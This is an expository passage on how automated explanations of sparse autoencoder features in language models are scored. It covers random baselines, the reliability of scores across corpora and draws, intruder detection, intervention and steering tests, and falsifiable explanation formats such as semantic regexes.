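Researchers often compare dictionaries by explaining and scoring a sample of features from each. If the explanations for dictionary A have a higher average score than those for dictionary B, they conclude that A's features are more interpretable. The title of *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) states a conclusion of this kind. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input.)

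Average scores show that A's features are more interpretable than B's only if two conditions hold. Features that the model can't have learned should score clearly lower than A's, and the gap between A and B should remain when something unrelated to the features changes, such as which passages the explainer read. Often, neither condition holds.

### Features of random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models.

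| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomized | All weights, drawn again with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into predictions |
| Control | The weights are trained, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

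Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was near chance. Scoring by detection gave similar results. The random models were also closer to the trained one than to the control on standard measures of reconstruction.

The gap between the trained and random versions' scores narrowed as the models grew. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

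Average scores can also fail to reveal a poor dictionary. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only two features for each number in the internal state, instead of 64, and with four active features per token instead of 32. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their explanations scored about as well. A more severe failure did show up in the scores, which fell sharply in the later layers when an SAE was trained on only a million tokens.

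One measure did separate trained models from random ones. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is one token's share of the feature's total activation in its top passages, and the sum runs over all tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature fires only on "papers" and 2 bits if its activation is split equally among four tokens. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It was usually lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way, so most of their features responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers.

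Entropy alone doesn't measure how abstract a feature is, because it was highest in the control, where the features had no consistent meaning. Entropy and score together are more informative. In the random models, explanations got worse as a feature's activation spread over more tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. An average score hides this difference because an accurate explanation of the word "papers" counts as much as one of a broad concept.

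### What a random network preserves

One reply to this experiment is that the explanations of random models' features may be true. Even in a model with random weights, the token "papers" starts out as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. At step 0, one feature in the fourth layer fired on "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, a vehicle's papers and students' papers, so a scorer that predicts activity on "papers" would be right. In the control, which removes this consistency, scores drop to chance.

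Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical argument for why the structure survives. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions plus noise:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, z lists how strongly each is present, and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions and the noise have changed, but z has just as many zeros as before, so an SAE could still find a sparse description. A real transformer also contains nonlinear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network with one such step. The outputs still had sparse structure, and for the word vectors they were even easier to describe sparsely than the inputs. The researchers leave open whether preserving or amplifying the inputs' sparse structure matters more in random transformers.

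A high score is evidence that a feature fires on the word "papers", even in a model with random weights, but it is not evidence that training gave the model a concept of written documents, because a random model can get the same score. Adding close negatives to the test would not solve this problem, because "the word 'papers'" is a correct explanation and would still score well.

Some explanations also made the random features sound more sophisticated than they were. In a re-randomized model, one feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as firing on nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that description might think the model had learned something about power.

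Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and one explainer. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, and they don't rule out that SAEs do. They recommend routinely running a random baseline.

### Partly random dictionaries

The SAE itself can also be random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE's encoder computes the features' activations, and its decoder holds their directions. The researchers built three baselines:

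| Version | Restriction | Explained variance | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Frozen decoder | The directions stay random | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder can change | 0.48 | 0.64 |

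These figures are for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most suitable feature separates texts that have a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts that don't. Guessing would give 0.50.

GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE and judged 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages per feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.87 for the baselines according to the study's abstract, and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder according to its main text. If feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 200 is 0.01. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 would then probably be real, but it is very small for a comparison between a trained dictionary and one that is supposed to be nearly random.

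The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, however. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r can be written as:

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

Training can set v to any vector perpendicular to r. The cosine between d and v is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 directions. This rules out a close match, but not a strong partial one.

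More importantly, an explanation of what activates a feature describes the encoder, which is fully trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. Freezing the encoder is the stricter test because it makes the activation patterns themselves random. The version with a frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The scores therefore distinguish trained activation patterns from random ones, but they can't show that the decoder has found the directions the model uses.

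That 30% is still a lot for features with random encoders, and it agrees with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that annotators saw patterns in the top sentences of most random directions in BERT. A researcher who presents only a dictionary's best features could find convincing examples even in a random dictionary.

The trained SAEs kept an advantage on other measures. Across three layers from two models, with three training runs each, the fully trained version was significantly better than a baseline in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing accuracy, and 20 of 30 comparisons on a test of editing facts by changing feature values. On the fact-editing test, however, the soft-frozen decoder did about as well in the main example (0.73, compared with 0.72). The interpretability scores come from a single run, so there is no similar significance test for them.

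Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and good explanations may be weak evidence too.

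For new types of SAE, the researchers recommend training all three baselines on the same data, scoring them with the same metrics and repeating the runs where possible. They also advise reading the gap separately for each metric, which is more useful than a single pass or fail because the best baseline in the table varies by metric.

### Repeating the measurement

Suppose dictionary A does beat every random baseline. Its lead over B could still come from the way the researchers happened to run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, using about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

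- the corpus (a mixed collection, web pages, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages they used
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, using three paraphrases of each explanation.

Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between features, and W is the variance of a single feature's score across repeated measurements. If the standard deviation is 0.1 both between features and between repeated scores for one feature, the ICC is 0.5. If the standard deviation of the repeated scores is 0.2 instead, the ICC is 0.2. The study treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

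| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A true ICC can't be negative, but an estimate can fall slightly below zero when features differ no more than chance would predict. Simulation scores from one draw therefore barely predict which features will score well on the next. Detection scores are fairly reliable when only the explainer changes, but not when the passages change.

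Most of this variation does not come from differences between the explanations. For one feature in Pythia-160M, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variables. The feature's simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Two runs that produce similar explanations may therefore not produce similar scores, so the scores need to be checked separately.

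The results for draws need some caution because the average scores varied more than independent random sampling would explain. For Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With 239 features, independent random draws should change the average by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus-8B followed almost the same sequence, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something must have affected all features in a draw alike, perhaps a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list. For Pythia-160M, these common shifts would limit the ICC to about 0.5 even if the features stayed in the same order in every draw. The actual ICC is close to zero, so the individual scores must also be very noisy. The published prompt also asks for one number per passage, although the study describes predictions for each token, so the result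 may not apply to simulation as OpenAI designed it.

Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 under every condition, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported medians of 0.73 to 0.77. If the scorer can hardly tell right marks from wrong ones, the differences between features' scores will be mostly noise. The low ICCs may therefore reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general.

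Longer tests can repair some of the unreliability. Detection used only ten activating and ten inactive passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about as much as the features typically differed from one another. If the errors in different draws are independent, the ICC of an average over m draws is:

m × ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

For detection on Pythia-160M, averaging five draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to 0.52, and averaging 20 would raise it to 0.81. Averaging can't help if the true ICC is zero, because then there is no stable difference to recover.

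### Comparing types of SAE

The researchers also divided the variation in scores among the four pipeline choices and the type of SAE. SAE type accounted for at most 3% of the variation, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15%. The corpus and the draw usually accounted for the most. Scores from papers that used different corpora or samples are therefore a poor basis for ranking their SAEs.

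This finding matters less for a comparison within one paper. If both dictionaries go through the same pipeline, the choice of corpus affects both, and noise in individual feature scores partly averages out. With 250 features per dictionary and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the scores, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.03. A gap of 0.15 would be easy to detect even if nobody could rank the individual features.

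But whether a gap is detectable may depend on the metric and the model. The next table gives average simulation and detection scores for three types of SAE. The standard type penalizes the total size of the activations, BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

| Type | Pythia-160M: simulation, detection | Apertus-8B: simulation, detection |
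|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.68, 0.66 | 0.51, 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.60, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.62 |
| Standard | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.64, 0.62 |

On Apertus-8B, BatchTopK comes last on simulation and first on detection. The standard type scores higher than Matryoshka on simulation in one model and lower in the other. Any of the three types could have ranked as the most interpretable in a paper that reported only one metric for one model. Dictionary size may account for part of the difference, since the Matryoshka dictionary for Apertus-8B had 51,200 features and the other two had 65,536.

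The average also depends on which features the researchers can score. On the mixed corpus, 258 of the sampled Pythia-160M features fired at least once, but only 143 had the full ten activating passages. Requiring all ten would exclude nearly half of the 258, mostly features that rarely fire. If set A has more of these features than set B, the requirement affects their averages differently.

### Steady averages, changing rankings

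An average can stay the same while every feature's score changes. If three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one corpus and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 on another, the average is 0.6 both times, but the best feature has become the worst. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports something similar. Across the four corpora, the average detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, and the average simulation score between 0.57 and 0.71. Yet the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus shared, on average, fewer than one feature with the top ten on another, which is no better than choosing features at random.

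Rewording the explanations had much less effect. On detection, the top-ten lists for two wordings typically shared nine features.

Some change between corpora is legitimate, because a feature may do different things in different kinds of text. The explanations of one feature were about bacteria and diseases on three corpora and about computer viruses on the fourth, and its simulation score stayed fairly high on all four (0.69 to 0.88). But the rankings also changed between two corpora of general text, where this is a less likely reason.

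This matters most to researchers who select features, for instance to study the 20 with the best explanations or to steer a model with them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the measurement on several random draws before selecting. If the ICC is below 0.5, or the overlap between top lists is less than twice what chance would give, the selection is unlikely to be reliable. The paper also recommends reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer, since other researchers can't interpret a score without them.

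### Scoring a feature without an explanation

Even after these precautions, a low score may be due to a poor explanation or to a feature that is hard to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* separates the two by leaving the explanation out. Its intruder detection test uses five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the task is to pick out the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

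The researchers did the intruder task themselves on 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. That is high given that people saw only 10 to 20 sets per feature on average. With ten sets and a true accuracy of 65%, a score has a standard error of 15 percentage points. People were mostly more accurate than Claude, so Claude was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see.

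In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four of the strongest passages were mixed with a weak one, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If most features were simply on or off and had one meaning, activation strength would make no difference and the result would be near chance, which is 20%. When four passages were weak and the fifth was strong, Llama did worse than chance, at about 13%. It may have picked one of the weak passages because they had less in common.

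Example embedding is a cheaper alternative. It works like embedding scoring but compares passages with one another instead of with an explanation, using a model with only 22 million parameters. For a new activating passage q, the formula is:

Δ = average cosine(q, activating passages) − average cosine(q, inactive passages)

If the two averages are 0.6 and 0.4, their difference, Δ, is 0.2. The same calculation is applied to a new inactive passage with the groups reversed, and the results over many passages give an AUROC. The AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70 for the strongest tenth of activations, but close to chance for the rest. The correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's scores on the same measure. The small model probably can't make correct use of the marks that show where the feature is active.

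Comparing intruder detection with an explanation's score helps to locate a failure:

| Intruder detection | Explanation's score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The passages have a pattern, but the explanation or the scorer misses it |
| Low | Low | The passages have no pattern that a reader can see |
| Low | High | Five passages are too few to show the pattern, or the scorer is using a cue in the test items |

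In the first case, a better explainer or a person can try again. If they fail too, the pattern may be one that people recognize but can't state briefly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that such a feature is still interpretable, because what matters is whether a person can intuitively tell the activating passages from the others. This definition is reasonable for comparing dictionaries, and it removes the explainer as a source of variation. It is less useful for telling another person what a feature does or predicting its behavior on new kinds of text.

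Intruder detection shares some weaknesses with the scores it replaces. The intruder is usually on a different topic, so a reader can often identify it from that alone. It also has as many random marks as the activating passages have on average, rounded down, which could be a cue of the kind that Chen found in fuzzing. The test would also be easy for the feature that fires on "papers" in an untrained model, so comparisons based on intruder detection need a random baseline as much as comparisons based on explanations do.

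## Does an explanation that predicts activation also predict what the feature does?

If the explanation "years" predicts a feature's activations perfectly, the feature carries information about whether the text mentions a year. But the model may use other parts of its internal state instead to predict the next word. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's value, or calculate from the model's weights what a change would do.

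### Information carried and information used

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates the difference with an internal state of two numbers that are always equal. Suppose both are 1 when the text mentions a year and 0 otherwise, and the model's output is the second number. The explanation "years" gets the same score for both numbers on any test of activations, and the output correlates perfectly with both. But changing the first number has no effect on the output, which depends only on the second.

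They also prove a general version. Let F(x) be the output for an internal state x, let x₀ be one of the observed states, and consider a second function:

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀)

If the direction ζ is perpendicular to every difference between observed states, F and G agree on all of those states but respond differently to an edit with a component along ζ. In the example, the observed states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so ζ can be (1, −1), and G is then the first number instead of the second. Because ζ can have any length and either sign, the observations are compatible with a positive or negative effect of any size.

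The proof covers only edits that leave the span of the observed states, so it matters less when the observations are varied. In the study's experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside that span. But each group had at most 11 prompts, which can span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions. A large corpus would span many more.

### Copying a value between runs

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons as the neurons' explanations suggest. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. To test a neuron explained as "years", a researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's value, then runs the 2023 prompt with the neuron set to that value. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the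 neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

This is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected. If the answer switches correctly for three of 40 pairs, the IIA is 7.5%. The model has to solve the original task perfectly, so that its own mistakes don't lower the neuron's score.

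The real experiments used concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the neuron explanations. In one task, the model converted miles to kilometers. In others, it put a verb in the past tense or named a country's capital. The researchers swapped the values of many neurons at once, from the top 1% of a ranking to all of them, and compared three rankings:

- GPT-4's explanations: neurons whose explanations name the concept, ordered by score
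- token correlation: neurons that are active on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and inactive on other tokens
- random order.

On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about the same IIA as random ones. The explanations did better than random only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than token correlation. Someone using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would usually do about as well choosing at random.

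However, the token-correlation ranking also uses only activations, so activations did help locate neurons that the model uses. That ranking had the advantage of coming from the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the passages of general text that activated each neuron most. Many of the explanations were also wrong about when the neuron activates. The difference between carrying information and using it therefore does not fully explain the poor result.

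Neurons may also be too small a unit for this test. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons with the highest token correlation, which is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior as expected.

### Scoring an explanation of the output

Paulo and colleagues use interventions to score explanations of what a feature does to the output. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature's value changed. A scorer then computes how probable the explanation z is after reading each text:

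S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If the log probability of "words about reputation" is −27 after a normal continuation and −22 after a changed one, that pair contributes 5. An explanation unrelated to the effect should average about zero.

The score is only comparable between features if the interventions are equally strong. A feature amplified until the model repeats one word forever would be easy to explain, but this would reveal little about its normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore fix the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal next-token probabilities p and the changed ones q:

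D(p, q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the divergence is zero if the intervention changes nothing. Puri and colleagues instead measure faithfulness by taking the best result from several settings.

One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation. Like the feature that promotes gendered pronouns, it activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, so its inputs are hard to describe and its detection score is only 0.6. It is easier to explain from its effect on the model's output, where the theme of reputation recurs.

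Explanations of trained SAE features scored higher than both explanations of features from a random SAE and explanations assigned to the wrong features. The intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with easily described inputs tended to have effects that were slightly harder to describe. Each feature had a separate explanation for each test, so the correlation doesn't show that accurate input explanations predict outputs badly.

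### Combining input and output descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources of evidence for a description. MaxAct is the usual method and uses the passages that activate the feature most. VocabProj uses the model's weights to find the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses:

w = U × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix that converts an internal state into a score for each token. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random passages and finds the tokens whose scores change most. VocabProj needs one matrix multiplication and TokenChange needs a few runs of the model, so both take far less compute than searching a corpus for activating passages.

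The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient because an overly broad description can pass. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random ones at matched strengths, then asked a judge model which of the three resulting sets of text fit the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

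MaxAct did better than VocabProj and TokenChange on the input test and generally worse on the output test. In the output test for one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge chose the right text for 49% of the MaxAct descriptions, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Combining all three sources worked best overall, and for Gemma 2 it improved on the best single source by 6–10% on both tests. A set of neuron descriptions selected for their simulation scores still did slightly better than the combination on the input test, though.

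The researchers also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one. For the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation. Similar descriptions may be less common among features in general, since a description had to predict both inputs and outputs to be included.

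Output descriptions can even help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for features that had never activated on a large corpus. The prompts activated 62% of these features in one type of dictionary and 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the model's starting token and one other token. With 1,600 prompts per feature, some successes may have been due to chance, but the results suggest that the tokens a feature promotes are often related to the tokens that activate it.

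### Whether activation scores predict effects

A feature can activate on an obvious concept but be useless for controlling the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that activates on "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer promoted the word "hair", although "hair" was not among the tokens that activated it most. Amplifying this feature by the right amount produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

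Each feature gets an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the rank and probability of those promoted tokens. In Gemma 2, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in later ones, and few features scored high on both. But the input score doesn't measure explanation quality. A feature that fires on "trade" and promotes "war" would have an input score of zero, even with a perfect explanation of when it fires.

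Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. That figure compares their results with an earlier study's. In their own replication, where scores range from 0 to 2, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer (1.9-fold) and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another (1.2-fold). Prompting the model instead of steering it scored 1.07.

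SAEs with better explanations steer somewhat better on average. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their average explanation scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. If there are no ties, the SAE with the better explanations also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more.

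Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The correlation between explanation scores and the improvement in steering from this selection was −0.07, with a 95% interval of −0.20 to 0.07. They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the most effective features. But they measured improvement as a percentage of each dictionary's original steering score, so dictionaries that already steered well had less room to improve. The final steering scores could still be related to interpretability.

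Guo and colleagues tested individual features on four models, with tasks such as naming a country's language. They compared two ways of predicting what happens when a feature is set to zero. One fits a straight line between the feature's activation and the log probability of the correct answer. The other uses the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each part of the internal state:

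predicted effect = edit · gradient

The gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed, compared with 17–35% for the straight-line fit. The straight-line fit scored below 50% partly because it used only activations on the final token. It therefore predicted no change for features that fire only on earlier tokens, which counted as wrong.

Ranking features by activation can miss those with larger effects on the output. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, but features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task. *Enhancing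 SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that picking those with the highest activation statistics is not the best way to choose features for steering.

The relationship can also depend on which effect researchers measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studies 270 features of a driving model. A feature's correlation with the car's sideways movement correctly predicted the direction of the intervention's effect for 59.7% of features. For path curvature, the figure was 40.3%.

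### Features for a single word

Features that fire on only one word are a good test of whether a correct explanation also predicts an effect, because there is little doubt about what activates them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features from six language models and measured the change in the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. They compared each feature with a random one of similar activation strength.

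Removing the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one dictionary. The researchers had selected features whose directions resemble the word's own vector, so removing one might lower the word's logit almost by construction. But the effect was still significant in eight of nine tests that compared these features with others whose directions were equally similar to that vector.

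The effects were often small. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the average logit change was −0.02 in the early layers and −0.26 in the late ones, which reduces the odds of the word by about 2% and 23% respectively if the other logits stay the same. Across the models, the logit changed by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, 38% of function-word features and 13% of ordinary noun features. A correct explanation of the input therefore predicts the direction of the average effect fairly well, but not whether a particular feature has a large effect.

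The answer also depends on the dictionary. After a feature was removed, the word's rank among possible next tokens stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features in the LlamaScope dictionaries, compared with 62–71% in the Gemma 2 dictionaries. Cho and colleagues take the LlamaScope result as evidence that other features carry the same information, but it could also mean that the removed features contributed little. The LlamaScope dictionaries also belong to different language models from the Gemma 2 ones, which could explain part of the difference.

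### Whether a failed intervention refutes an explanation

Defenders of input explanations can fairly object that the interventions by Huang and colleagues don't refute "days of the week", because that explanation was meant to describe when a neuron activates, not what effect it has. GPT-4 was given only activations when it wrote the explanations, and an accurate description of them stays accurate even if the neuron has no effect on the model's output. Such a description can also be useful. A feature that reliably activates on text about fraud can flag that text whether or not the model uses the feature.

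But the reply limits what a high score can justify. Anyone who edits a model, steers it or names a feature as the reason for an answer relies on a claim about the feature's effects. Huang and colleagues are right that this claim needs its own test. Explanations often don't make clear whether they include it. "This feature represents years" could describe only when the feature activates, or also how the model uses it.

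### When interventions mislead

An intervention can also show no effect even when the model uses the feature. Suppose two features both encode the year, and the model answers correctly if either one is present. Removing just one leaves the answer correct, so each looks unused, but removing both would make it wrong. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers features in both directions instead of removing them.

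Steering has the opposite problem because it can create internal states that never occur naturally. The repeated "school" appeared when the "primary" feature was set to a strength that ordinary text may never produce. Copying a value from another run keeps that value realistic, but the combination may still be unnatural, because one neuron then carries 2000 while the rest of the state carries 2023. *Many Are My Names* therefore interprets only the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size. Gradients avoid large edits, but their predictions are reliable only for small changes. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the prediction was off by more than half its size for most features when the edit was five times the feature's highest observed activation.

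Some effects are too small to detect. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of features in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model did not respond within the tested range, compared with 46% in a later layer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is particularly insensitive because it counts an effect only if the answer switches. If a neuron raises the probability of "2001" from 1% to 2%, the change doesn't count. Measuring probabilities would reveal such an effect, given enough prompts, and a sequential test can control the error rate while researchers keep adding prompts.

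A measured effect of zero can result from a programming error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small test model in which a feature's direction pointed the opposite way from the property it matched. The steering code pushed in the wrong direction and the model clipped the resulting negative value, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

A feature's effects can also vary with context, so an average effect near zero may combine positive effects on some prompts with negative effects on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a feature's effects are similar across contexts before treating them as a single function.

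A null result is more convincing if the same intervention has an effect where one is expected. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, swapping all the neurons in a layer, or in several consecutive layers, did change the answers, so their method could detect neurons that the model uses, at least in large groups. The method can't rule out that a single neuron with an accurate explanation makes a small contribution.

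## What makes a feature explanation falsifiable?

A test can refute an explanation only if the explanation rules out something that could happen. The philosopher Karl Popper used this condition to separate science from pseudo-science. His lecture *Science* (Popper, 1957) describes a good theory as "a prohibition: it forbids certain things to happen". Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that the sun bends starlight, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it doesn't. By contrast, Alfred Adler's psychology could attribute both drowning a child and dying in an attempt to save one to feelings of inferiority, so neither act could count against it.

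A feature explanation is falsifiable if a reader can tell from it which passages should activate the feature and which should not. Even an overly broad explanation can be falsifiable. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and one passage about a bus stop can refute it because the feature does not fire there. "Text related to stopping" is harder to refute, because readers could disagree about whether a bus stop, a red light or the word "quit" should activate the feature.

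### Wording that avoids refutation

Huang and colleagues found many vague phrases in GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. One explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This fits whether or not the neuron is active on question marks, since they are sentence-ending punctuation but not periods. "References to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" also follows a general concept with a narrower one. Neither explanation makes clear how the neuron should respond to examples that fit only the general concept.

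More than 30% of the explanations, or over 92,000, contain the phrase "related to". In "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be other Italian dishes, pizza ingredients or both. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean words that begin with those letters or include negative prefixes such as "un" and "in". Popper criticized astrology for the same vagueness, which makes its predictions hard to prove wrong.

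Vague wording also distorts the tests. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, which is fair to the explainer but leaves a vaguer explanation with fewer sentences on which it can fail. In detection and simulation, the scorer has to answer even when the explanation is ambiguous, so it picks an interpretation. If it correctly guesses that "related food items" includes pasta, the explanation gets credit for the scorer's guess.

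### A stricter language

Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language or another formal system. Boggust and colleagues go part of the way with semantic regexes, named after the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. The explainer combines a few fixed elements:

| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol, an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
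| Lexeme, any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field, a category of meaning | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context, a restriction on the subject | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state", but not "blue skies" |
| Sequence, one element after another | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | "7 p.m." |

A vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. An explanation of the "stop" feature could be `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`. Unlike the description "the word 'stop', especially after 'don't'", this pattern clearly excludes the "stop" in "bus stop".

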